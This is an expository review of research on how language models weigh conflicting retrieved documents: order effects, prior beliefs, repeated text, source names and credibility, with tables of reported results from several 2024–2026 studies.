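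The effect isn't uniform. In another test, the researchers invented 48 pairs of products and wrote four texts in different genres from a single advertising brief. Presenting the four texts as separate records instead of one raised the probability of the advertised answer by 10 to 27 points in three models, but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. When the four texts had independent origins, separating them made little difference to Qwen3-8B on average, because a gain of 41 points in one order of presentation was roughly offset by a loss of 50 points in the reverse order.

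### The same two health pages in both orders

In GroupQA, the order of the passages affected the models' answers, though it never should, because rearranging passages adds no evidence. When the models saw one passage on each side, they were more likely to keep their prior answer if the passage that agreed with it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 3.5 points.

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) reports much larger effects on health questions. It uses a dataset from *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) that contains 920 pairs of web pages. In each pair, one page supports the scientifically correct answer to a question and the other contradicts it. The pages come from the open web, so many are informal, and they average 2,347 words. Six open-weight models read the question and then both pages, and had to answer yes or no. Each model saw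 every pair in both orders.

Without any pages, the models averaged 82.4% accuracy. With only the correct page they reached 91.6%, and with only the incorrect page they fell to 42.5%. When they had both, accuracy was 82.5% with the correct page first and 71.4% with the incorrect page first. In the less favourable order, then, the models would have done better with no search results at all. Han and colleagues give the figures for each model:

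| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, incorrect page first | Answers that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% |

Reversing the order of the pages changed about 105 of Qwen3.5-9B's 920 answers, though its accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between the two orders, a gap that could be chance. Moving the incorrect page to the front turned about 62 right answers into wrong ones and about 43 wrong answers into right ones (estimates derived from the published figures). These changes mostly cancel in the average, so the model looks almost immune to page order if one compares only the two accuracy figures.

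Moving the incorrect page to the front lowered the models' accuracy by 11 points on average but their confidence by only about one point, so confidence gave little warning of the errors. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer. In one example, the question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. One page recommends workouts to raise "heart-protecting" HDL cholesterol and reduce triglycerides, and the other says that exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol. A careful reader might have noticed that the two pages are partly compatible, but Qwen3-8B answered "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, with a probability of almost 100% each time.

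The 920 pairs cover only 81 different questions, but Han and colleagues treat each pair as a separate case in their significance tests, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The models are small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the reasoning mode in the two models that use it by default, so the results shouldn't be applied to the largest models of 2026.

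### Why the first passage wins in some tests and the last in others

Zhang and colleagues' earlier results on the same dataset are more mixed. GPT-4o scored 94.5% with the correct page first and 81.1% with it last, so the problem wasn't limited to small models. But BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B did better with the correct page last, scoring 57.3% against 51.4%. Meditron3-8B showed almost no difference, although Han and colleagues later measured a gap of 7 points for it. This may be partly because Han and colleagues put the prompts into a chat format for models that have one.

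The BioMed-Llama result deserves less weight than the others. The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a model that always answered "no" would be more accurate than BioMed-Llama in either order. Because BioMed-Llama can barely do the task, the advantage it gives to the last position may not reveal much about how it weighs evidence.

Still, both advantages have a plausible explanation. Earlier studies that Naphade cites found that models make better use of material near the beginning and end of a long input than of material in the middle, and that they give extra attention to the very first tokens. With only two passages, one is near the beginning and the other is near the end, right before the model starts its answer. Which passage has the greater advantage could then depend on the model, the length of the pages or the layout of the prompt. Nobody has shown that this accounts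 for the HealthContradict results, but it would explain why researchers disagree about which position models favour.

Even within a single model, small changes of wording alter the size of the order effect. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Google's small Gemma 4-e4b model two short notes that recommended different options, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". Fitch swapped both the order of the notes and the option each one recommended, to separate the effect of order from the model's preference for particular words. The first note had an advantage in all ten versions of the test, which differed only in their headings and phrasing. Moving a note from second place to first multiplied the odds of its answer by about 1.4 in the version with the weakest effect and by about 5.9 in the version with the strongest.

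The advantage was strongest when the two notes had neutral headings and differed only in the option they recommended. When Fitch compared labels and position directly, labels such as "official guideline" or "team update" generally mattered more. The study used only 13 pairs of words and one small model, so it can't establish how large order effects are in real searches. It does suggest that a figure such as GroupQA's 3.5 points depends as much on the particular prompt as on the model.

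## The model's prior beliefs

A careful reader's prior beliefs should affect their answer, unlike the order or repetition of documents, because Bayes' rule updates the odds the reader assigned before reading. Researchers therefore have to work out how much of a model's dependence on its prior beliefs is justified.

### How researchers measure a prior

The simplest way to find a model's prior belief is to ask the question without passages and record the answer. Xie and colleagues added a check, because a model may rate two answers about equally. They then presented the model's own supporting background to it as a passage and asked again. The answer changed in 0.7% to 16.6% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They dropped those cases, so their results apply to fairly firm beliefs.

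The probability a model assigns to its answer gives more detail than the answer alone. Naphade used the probability of "Yes" before the model read any documents, rescaled so that "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer. Such probabilities can be far from the chance that the answer is right. Llama 3 8B's answers without documents had an average probability of 0.73, but only 23% were correct. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.68 and 47%. These probabilities may still show which questions a model is surer about, but they make poor priors for Bayes' rule.

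### One false passage

ClashEval measures how often a false document overrides a model's correct prior belief. GPT-4o wrote more than 1,200 questions from web pages in six domains: drug dosages, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. The researchers then altered the answer in each page. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with slight to comical variants. For example, "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

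Six models answered each question without a document and then with one. Wu and colleagues report how often a model followed the page when either the page or its own answer was right, but not both:

| Model | Followed a wrong page when its own answer was right | Followed a right page when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
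| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 overrode their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, although the paper's abstract gives that figure for models in general. Claude Opus followed wrong pages about half as often as GPT-4o and accepted correct ones just as readily, so a general distrust of documents can't explain its resistance.

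The models followed a page less often when its value was further from their own answer. This makes sense, since a page that gives ten times the usual dose of a drug probably contains an error. They also followed it less often when they were more confident in their own answer. When the probability of a model's own answer was 10 percentage points higher, the model followed the page 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the domain. Bayes' rule predicts both tendencies, but the experiment can't show whether they were the right size.

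Trusting the retrieved page can also be the right choice. GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly without a document and 94% with the unaltered page. On news questions, its accuracy rose from 9% to 97%. A model does well to follow search results if they seldom contain errors, and Wu and colleagues point out that they deliberately included an unusual number of errors. GPT-4 also followed pages less often when the prompt encouraged reasonable judgement than when it demanded strict adherence to the text, so models in these tests may sometimes have adopted a page's answer because the prompt told them to.

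False pages also had less influence when the model saw related pages alongside them. Adding four related pages lowered GPT-4o's rate of following a wrong value from 58% to 38%, but its rate of following a right one only from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus benefited less, with its rate falling from 29% to 24% for wrong values and from 90% to 78% for right ones.

### A passage on each side

In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 kept 8.9% of the PopQA answers it had given from memory when every passage opposed them, but 65.4% when it saw one passage on each side. On StrategyQA, the share rose from 13.0% to 72.8%. Xie and colleagues call the preference for the agreeing passage "confirmation bias", and describe it as seemingly in contradiction with the model's readiness to drop its answers when every passage opposes them.

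An unbiased reader could abandon a remembered answer when every passage opposes it, yet still favor that answer when the passages are split. Suppose the odds on the remembered answer are 2 to 1. Two opposing passages with a combined likelihood ratio of 1/20 lower the odds to 0.1, a probability of 9%. Two equally strong passages on opposite sides cancel out, leaving the odds at 2 to 1, or 67%. These invented numbers give results close to GPT-4's, although the share of answers a model keeps isn't the same as a probability. Preferring the agreeing passage is a bias only if the model's initial odds weren't justified.

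A model's remembered answer is sometimes wrong. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, one model remembered Martin Ransohoff, while the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Without documents, GPT-4 answered only 50.8% of the PopQA questions correctly. It preferred its own answers most strongly on the best-known subjects, where it kept about 80% of them. That may be reasonable if it is more often right about those subjects, but the overall figures mix right and wrong memories, so they don't show whether keeping an answer helped.

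The preference also varied between models. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT kept 43.0% of its PopQA answers and Vicuna-7B kept 45.9%, both less than half. Llama2-7B kept 58.4% on average, but this depended heavily on passage order. It kept 33.3% when the agreeing passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. The model had also written the agreeing passage itself, and models of that period tended to favour their own text anyway.

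### Do larger models shift less?

Naphade concludes from GroupQA that larger models are harder to move from their prior beliefs. The paper defines "plasticity" as the average absolute change in the probability of "Yes" after the model reads all the passages on a question:

$$\mathrm{PL}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|P(\text{Yes}\mid q_i,D_i)-P(\text{Yes}\mid q_i)\big|$$

Here *D*ᵢ is the set of passages for question *q*ᵢ. The vertical bars take the absolute value of each change, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel. If one answer moves from 0.9 to 0.1 and another from 0.1 to 0.9, the average change is 0.8 with the bars and zero without them.

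The paper gives a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, and concludes that the smaller model is about ten times as volatile. But these figures are close to the changes in the models' average probabilities. Llama's average rose by 0.007, from 0.681 to 0.688, and DeepSeek's rose by 0.078, from 0.551 to 0.629. Naphade appears to have reported the signed difference, in which upward and downward shifts cancel.

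The change in a model's average can be a misleading measure of how much its answers moved. Gemini's average barely changed, from 0.640 to 0.641, yet reading the passages changed 21.5% of its answers, the most of the four models. Llama changed 12.1% of its answers. If its average absolute shift were 0.0074, those answers could have moved by only about 6 percentage points on average, even if no other answer moved. This suggests an error but doesn't prove one, because the yes-or-no answers and the probabilities came from different prompts. Still, the tenfold gap between DeepSeek and Llama can't support the claim about the size of the shifts, because it may only mean that DeepSeek's leaned towards "Yes" while Llama's were more balanced.

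Naphade also tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 100 questions, and fitted the curve

$$\text{plasticity}=0.180\times(\text{billions of parameters})^{-0.097}$$

The curve gives 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion. The second figure is about 16 times the value reported for Llama-3.1-70B, so the curve probably comes from a different calculation. If the curve is right, larger models shift less, but the decline is gradual, and model size explains only about half of the variation.

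Even a correct measurement of this kind wouldn't prove that larger models give evidence too little weight. GroupQA's passages are split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", so a model that weighs them well might often have little reason to change its estimate. The same evidence also changes a probability less when it is already near 0% or 100%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability from 50% to 80%, but from 95% to only 98.7%. A model with more confident priors would therefore look less flexible even if it gave the evidence the same weight.

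Xie and colleagues' results don't show a consistent effect of size either. When both passages opposed the remembered answer, Llama2-7B kept 2.6% of its PopQA answers and Llama2-70B kept 3.0%. On StrategyQA, with one passage supporting the remembered answer and one opposing it, Llama2-7B kept 84.5% and Llama2-70B kept 57.8%.

Some newer evidence suggests that a strong model can fail to revise an answer. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when later information undermines it. GPT-5.1 correctly changed "yes" to "no" in only 3.5% of such cases, while the small Gemma-4-12B handled updates that went against its answer almost as well as updates that supported it. Several models correctly labelled an update as weakening the conclusion and still answered "yes". However, the models were holding on to a conclusion from earlier in the same exchange, which may differ from holding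 on to something learned in training.

### Laboratory reports that contradict each other

Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested current models on a puzzle in which prior belief competes with a known best answer. Suppose that laboratories A, B and C ran some of the same experiments, and that a copying accident reversed all the results in some laboratories' records, so that increases appear as decreases. If A and B report the same direction for a shared experiment, the accident reversed either both records or neither. If they report opposite directions, it reversed exactly one. With *x* = 1 for a reversed record and *x* = 0 for an unchanged one, three shared experiments might give

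$$x_A\oplus x_B=0,\qquad x_B\oplus x_C=0,\qquad x_A\oplus x_C=1$$

The symbol ⊕, "exclusive or", gives 0 when two values match and 1 when they differ. These constraints can't all hold, because the first two imply that A matches C. A solver can at best find the assignment of 0s and 1s that satisfies the most constraints.

Each test case had 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. Of these constraints, 22 came from shared experiments and two came from laboratories whose status was given in the prompt. In each case, exactly one assignment satisfied 23 constraints, another satisfied 22, and the rest satisfied at most 21.

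The researchers then turned the 22 experiments into 44 short reports, one from each laboratory involved, without saying which reports described the same experiment. In the "biology-favoured" version, the second-best assignment fitted expected biology much better than the best one did. To make a neutral version, the researchers reversed the finding in both reports of selected experiments. For example, two laboratories had reported that a treatment lowered the activity of a gene called CXCL10. In the neutral version, both reported an increase. This changed the biology, but the laboratories still agreed, so the constraint stayed the same.

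Two further versions kept the biology-favoured reports and asked the model to look for a formal representation first. One of them added a sentence saying that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment. It didn't identify the pairs. Zeevi and colleagues ran 48 cases in each version and counted how often a model found the best assignment:

| Model | Constraints stated directly | Biology-favoured reports | Neutral reports | Biology-favoured, asked to formalise | The same, told of the pairs |
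|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 65% | 77% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73% | 27% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 13% | 31% | 31% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 27% | 79% | 44% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 31% | 79% | 56% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 0% | 69% | 8% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 could solve the puzzle, but it chose the runner-up in 34 of the 48 biology-favoured cases and in only one of the neutral cases. The biology generally affected the Claude models more than the GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of 12.5 points from the neutral reports could be chance (95% confidence interval −4.2 to 29.2). GPT-5.6 Terra gained 33 points, but it was also weaker at the puzzle.

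The records were synthetic, and each model answered each version of a case only once. GPT-5.6 Sol also helped write the experiments and proposed which results to expect based on biology. Nobody independently checked those proposals, so "expected biology" here means the results GPT-5.6 Sol proposed.

### When a sound prior should count

Opus 5 was arguably being sensible. A biologist who reads many surprising results has good reason to suspect the records, and Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that satisfying more constraints is more scientifically correct.

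A rough calculation shows how strong this reply is. In the biology-favoured version, the runner-up agreed with expectation on 15 to 21 more reports than the best assignment, or about eight to ten more experiments. If expectations are right only 60% of the time, each of those experiments favours the runner-up by a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and eight independent ones favour it by 1.5⁸, or about 26. The best assignment satisfies one more constraint, which favours it by 0.95/0.05, or 19, if 5% of constraints are wrong. The runner-up is therefore slightly ahead, even with such a weak prior.

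However, every version of the prompt allowed for one inconsistent relation. Read strictly, this rules out the runner-up, which violates two constraints, so a prior that favors it would not make it a valid answer.

The sentence about pairs also counts against the reply. Adding it raised Opus 5's score from 44% to 92% without changing the biology. If Opus 5 had already compared the paired reports and found the biology more convincing, the reminder should have made little difference. Opus 5 could also find the pairs without help, since it solved 79% of the neutral cases. The most likely explanation is that it often accepted the expected answer instead of making the comparison. This is a guess, because the researchers saw only final answers.

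### Counting the prior once

A better test would measure how much weight the prior receives. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose one that can be written as

$$\text{final log-odds}=w\times\text{prior log-odds}+\text{weight of the new evidence}$$

Under Bayes' rule, *w* is 1. A value above 1 means the prior counts again when the model interprets the evidence, which is bias in the ordinary sense. A value below 1 means the model discards some of what it had learned. If the prior odds are 4 to 1 and a passage has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, the final odds should be 2 to 1. With *w* = 1.5 they stay at 4 to 1, as if the passage weren't there, and with *w* = 0.5 they fall to 1 to 1.

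To test how much a model relies on its prior beliefs, researchers give it equally strong evidence about answers it finds more or less likely, then plot its final log-odds against its prior log-odds and measure the slope. They don't need to know how strong the evidence is, because using the same strength throughout moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

Kawada and Kellis found values of *w* between 0.20 and 0.65 for nine open-weight models on arithmetic problems. Each model saw an answer proposed by a user or a calculator, such as 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct answer is 127). The models adopted a wrong answer more readily if they already found it likely, which looks like confirmation bias, but they still gave their priors too little weight. Favoring evidence that fits its prior therefore doesn't prove that a model overuses that prior. It is unknown whether the same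 holds for web pages full of argument, which are a very different kind of evidence from a bare number.

Careful readers can't predict which way new evidence will change their beliefs, because if they could, they should have changed them already. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, by checking whether a model's starting belief predicted how its belief changed as it reasoned step by step. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, higher starting beliefs went with larger upward shifts, a sign of entrenchment. The effect was small on forecasting questions, where a starting belief 10 points higher added about 0.4 points per step.

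He et al. studied the models' own reasoning, not their response to retrieved passages, so their result doesn't contradict the arithmetic one. A model could become more confident in a belief by reasoning about it and still give it up too easily when a tool returns a different answer. Their test also wouldn't suit an experiment like Naphade's repetition test, in which every passage opposed the model's prior belief, because any reader's shift in belief would then be predictable.

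Other recent work suggests that models err in their use of priors, but not always in the same direction. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs from material in the prompt. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), prior knowledge helped models on average but not reliably, and the models tended to overreact to new data.

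Neither Xie and colleagues nor Zeevi and colleagues measured *w*. Researchers could measure it for the laboratory puzzle by keeping the constraints fixed, varying how strongly the biology favours the runner-up, and comparing the model's final log-odds with its log-odds when it sees only the biology.

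## Source names, dates and signs of credibility

A retrieved passage often comes with a publisher's name, a web address or a date. These details are evidence too, because a passage's likelihood ratio depends partly on how often its source is right. Suppose a civil registry and a social media user give different birth dates for the same person, and one of the two dates must be correct. If the registry is right 95% of the time, the user is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, even starting odds become

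$$1\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.30}{0.70}\approx 8.1$$

in favour of the registry's date, a probability of 89%. A second independent user who agrees with the first would lower the odds to 3.5, and it would take four such users to make their date the likelier one. The percentages are invented, but a model that weighs sources well should behave in roughly this way.

### How a source's name moves an answer

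*Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. It used 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset, so that knowledge from training couldn't decide the answer. Changing one detail at a time, such as a birth date or a budget, to another plausible value produced 7,440 pairs of otherwise identical tables. When neither table had a source, the models chose the altered value 49% to 54% of the time, so the two versions were about equally believable.

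The sources were fictional as well. They included government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers such as the "Hearthview District Daily Sun", social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals with ordinary names. Each model saw two conflicting tables and a question with two possible answers. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer and calculated the source preference as

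$$\mathrm{SP}=P(A\mid C')-P(A\mid C)$$

Here *A* is the answer in one of the tables, *C* is the pair of tables without sources, and *C*′ is the same pair with a source named above each table. A positive value means naming the sources moved the model towards *A*. The researchers averaged this value over all pairs, with the tables in both orders.

In an example with invented numbers, one table gives the fictional Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, another gives 14 August 1987, and a model favours whichever table comes first. Without sources, the model gives the 1986 date a probability of 70% when its table is first and 30% when it is second. With the registry named above the 1986 table and a social media user above the other, the probabilities rise to 78% and 42%. Naming the sources therefore adds 8 points in one order and 12 in the other, an average of 10. The 78% alone would greatly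 overstate the model's preference for the registry, because it also reflects the preference for the first table.

All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users. In the combined ranking, government came first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. This order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instruction, and most models still produced it when they were allowed to decline to answer.

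The models also favoured newspapers with a high circulation and social media users with many followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article ID, so a large number alone didn't cause it. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

A source's name may matter more when little else separates the two sides. This may explain the apparent conflict between these results and those of Wan and colleagues, who found that adding an author's name and phone number to a passage didn't make models more likely to favor it. Their passages differed in many other ways, including how closely they matched the question, while the fictional tables differed only in one value and the source. The size of the preference also depends on the opposing source. In Gemma 3 4B, a table attributed to a government agency gained 29.6 points against one with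 no source, but only 3.4 against one attributed to a social media user.

The researchers created a suitable kind of government agency for each type of entity, such as a civil registry for people. This gave government sources an advantage over the others, because they were often the bodies that would keep the record in question. The models may have favoured the relevant record-keeper rather than government in general, so the ranking doesn't show how they would treat, for example, a government's account of how well its own policy worked.

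### Counting sources and counting text

The researchers next tested whether extra support could overturn the preference for a government agency over a social media user. They varied how many users backed the opposing answer and how many times its table appeared. The average change in source preference, in percentage points, was:

| | One user named | Two users named |
|---|---|---|
| Users' table shown once | 0 (starting point) | 6.17 |
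| Users' table shown twice | 30.04 | 33.90 |

All 13 models switched from the government's answer to the social media answer when the social media table appeared twice, whether the copies came from two users or one. When the table appeared once with both users named above it, the models kept the government's answer.

A second copy of the text therefore moved the models by 28 to 30 points, while a second source moved them by only 4 to 6. These differences are approximate because the paper reports how large each change was but not its direction. Even so, the models responded mainly to the amount of text. A reader who counted sources would ignore the second copy and give the second user the same weight in both layouts.

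Switching to the users' answer can be correct. If the agency were right 80% of the time and two independent users were each right 70% of the time, the answer the users agreed on would be more likely to be right than the agency's. Its likelihood would be the same whether the system printed their claim once or twice.

Giving weight to the second copy is a clearer error than the one in GroupQA, where paraphrases of one page changed more answers than distinct pages did. A model could mistake a paraphrase for a new source, but here the text and username were identical both times. Most models even preferred a table with no source to one with a named source when the unsourced table appeared twice. People make a related error, called the illusory truth effect, in which they rate a claim as more accurate if they have seen it before.

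Fine-tuning reduced the bias in one small model. A developer could also merge identical passages and list all their sources above a single copy. That would remove most of the advantage of repetition, but the second name had only a small effect, which suggests that models might then give genuine corroboration too little weight.

### Real newspapers, journals and shops

Models can learn about the reputations of real outlets in training. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4. They prepared pairs of news articles with the same content, attached the names of different outlets and asked the models which article had the higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with academic journals and online shops.

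The larger models generally had strong and similar preferences about sources. These preferences also depended on the subject, as they should. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers, but only 19% for computer vision papers.

Models were less consistent when the same source appeared in a different form. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the name, but in only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age and its founding year, although these give the same information. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit such weaknesses by impersonating a trusted outlet. The fictional registry supports this warning, since it had no record of accuracy and gained its advantage from an official-sounding name.

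Choosing by outlet wasn't clearly wrong in this test, because the articles had the same content and an outlet's reputation is somewhat related to its journalistic standards. When a model has no other basis for choosing, even a slight preference can decide every choice.

Khan and colleagues therefore ran another test with articles that did differ. They used coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports side by side. Each model picked one of three articles, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and showing the names strengthened an existing tendency to pass over right-leaning articles. But they would pick a right-leaning article if it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes made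 the imbalance worse.

Newer models behave similarly when they run their own searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. Another model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each search result met. The researchers then examined pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the tested model selected only one.

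The typical model selected the worse result 68% of the time when that result came from a source the model favoured and the better result came from one it avoided. The rate was 2% when the sources were swapped, and 19% when the model had no clear preference between them.

Those figures may overstate the influence of the names. Song and colleagues classed a source as favoured when a model selected its results more often in the same set of searches. If one website wrote fuller descriptions, the effect of those descriptions would count as a preference for the source. To rule this out, the researchers swapped the sources shown on two equally suitable results and left the text unchanged. The names still had a substantial effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model, which selected a product 27 points more often under a favoured shop's name than under the other shop's, and a research paper 14 points more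 often under a favoured source.

A source's reputation can be useful evidence when a document leaves something out. If a page gives no price, for example, a shop's reputation for low prices helps to fill in the missing information, and some models reasoned this way. The reputation should count for less once the price is known. When the researchers added the same price to both products, five models selected the favoured shop's product less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. But they still selected it 59% to 94% of the time, so the missing price explained only part of the preference.

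Training can create a preference of this kind. Song and colleagues trained three small models on examples in which an invented shop offered the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. They had learned a useful rule about the shop but kept applying it when the descriptions showed that it didn't help.

### Newer evidence and more reliable evidence

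A model should give a newer page extra weight when the facts may have changed, as with a regulator's current limit on a food additive, but not automatically for a fixed fact such as a person's date of birth. It also needs to consider warnings about reliability, which may be a reason to prefer an older source.

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) studied both clues in seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers generated risk scores that changed from minute to minute. Each model had to predict whether the next score would be above or below 0.5, using a series of readings and a written summary that pointed to opposite answers.

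In the recency test, the readings and the summary were timestamped and covered different periods, and the newer one was always right. In the reliability test, they covered the same period, but the researchers either deleted half the readings or added a note that the data behind the summary were incomplete or corrupted. The undamaged source was always right. The models followed the newer source more consistently than they followed the undamaged one.

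This suggests that a warning about poor data may not be enough to stop a small model from relying on those data. It doesn't prove that the models gave dates too much weight, because a recent reading is especially useful for predicting the next minute, and a series with half its values missing can still show a clear trend. The damaged source was always wrong in this test, but a reader couldn't tell that from the damage alone.

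The models did worst when the researchers added a false forecast from an outside tool. According to the prompt, the tool had analysed the same observations the model saw, so the forecast supplied little or no independent evidence. Even so, some models gave its definite prediction more weight than the observations. The accuracy of the Qwen3 and Gemma models often fell close to zero when the forecast came after the observations, but improved substantially when the observations came last. The Llama and Mistral models resisted the forecasts better.

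### A document against the user

The person asking a question may also suggest an answer, and a retrieved document may contradict it. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They used multiple-choice questions on common sense and mathematics, and attributed similarly worded claims to either a user or a document.

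One study estimated how much a correct claim from a user or a document multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o mini on common-sense questions, the figure was 12.1 for a user and 18.4 for a document. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 0.66, and a ratio below 1 means that documents had more influence.

The ratio was below 1, meaning that the model preferred documents to users, in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. The preference was usually modest, with an average ratio of 0.895. It was stronger after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the Llama models, the average ratio fell from 1.19 before post-training to 0.85 afterwards. When the claims included details that fitted the question instead of just stating an answer, the ratio rose to 0.97 on one question set and 0.99 on the other, so the models made almost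 no distinction between users and documents.

Li and colleagues made users and documents right and wrong equally often, so the label "document" did not indicate whether a claim was accurate. In ordinary use, a retrieved page may well be more reliable than a user's guess. But most of the models accepted outside claims without distinguishing correct ones from incorrect ones. On average, they kept a correct answer only 31% to 41% of the time when a user or document contradicted it, and less often when the wrong claim came from a document.

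### Whether institutions deserve the preference

*Whose Facts Win?* describes trust in institutions as generally good, but doesn't recommend that models always follow the ranking. Outside interests can lobby or capture an institution. Institutions also tend to reproduce the inequalities of their society, so a member of a marginalised group may be more credible than an official account. Individuals can have relevant expertise too. In a 1951 experiment, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible about atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Khan and colleagues don't take a side on source preferences either, because these could help users find good information or keep useful but less familiar sources out of view.

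Deferring to an institution makes most sense when it keeps the relevant record and has little reason to falsify it, as with a birth date. The case for deferring is weaker when the institution is defending its own conduct. Ranking types of source doesn't help much with a question such as whether aspartame causes cancer, because IARC, JECFA and the FDA are all official bodies. A reader has to compare what each body assessed and which studies it used.

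These experiments also can't show how much source names affect ordinary answers. Forcing a model to choose between two equally plausible dates can turn a slight preference into a decision. Real documents contain arguments and other details that a model can weigh. *Whose Facts Win?* used short English tables and naming patterns that were partly American, without step-by-step reasoning. Song and colleagues used newer models and real websites, but choosing a hotel or a paper is different from deciding whether a claim is true. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026 on real institutions that disagree about a fact.

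## Whether answers report the conflict and the real reasons for the choice

A publisher's name, a second copy of a page or a change in the order of the results can alter a model's answer, and a person who reads only the answer will not see this. To decide how much to rely on the answer, they need to know whether the documents disagreed and why the model chose one side. A model can describe the disagreement fairly and still give a false reason for its conclusion.

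### What a good answer does with each type of conflict

Some disagreements between sources don't belong in an answer. If nine pages give the correct date of a concert and a tenth gets it wrong because of a typo, reporting a dispute would mislead the reader. Cattan and colleagues therefore sorted search results into five types and described how a model should answer for each. The examples below come from their dataset, CONFLICTS, and the numbers in brackets show how many of its 458 queries are of each type.

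| Type | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict (161) | When did the Titanic set sail? One page gives 10 April 1912, another April 1912. | Gives the answer directly, without adding doubt or alternatives |
| Complementary information (115) | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? One page reports that bus lanes can make buses faster, another that Americans get to work sooner by car. | Combines the partial answers without presenting them as a debate |
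| Conflicting opinions or research results (115) | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? One page calls it an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes, another advises people with diabetes against it. | Reports the disagreement and summarises each side neutrally |
| Outdated information (62) | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? Pages of different ages give 35, 37 and 38. | Gives the latest figure and may mention older ones |
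| Misinformation (5) | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page gives 4 April 2017, another 30 May 2017. | Ignores the wrong date and relies on trustworthy pages |

To tell complementary information from real conflict, the annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all the pages. By that test, IARC's and JECFA's findings on aspartame are complementary. For the last two types, the annotators also had to work out which page was right. In the *Prison Break* example, the page with the correct date gives 30 May as the date of the final episode, so whoever wrote the other page probably confused the end of the season with the start.

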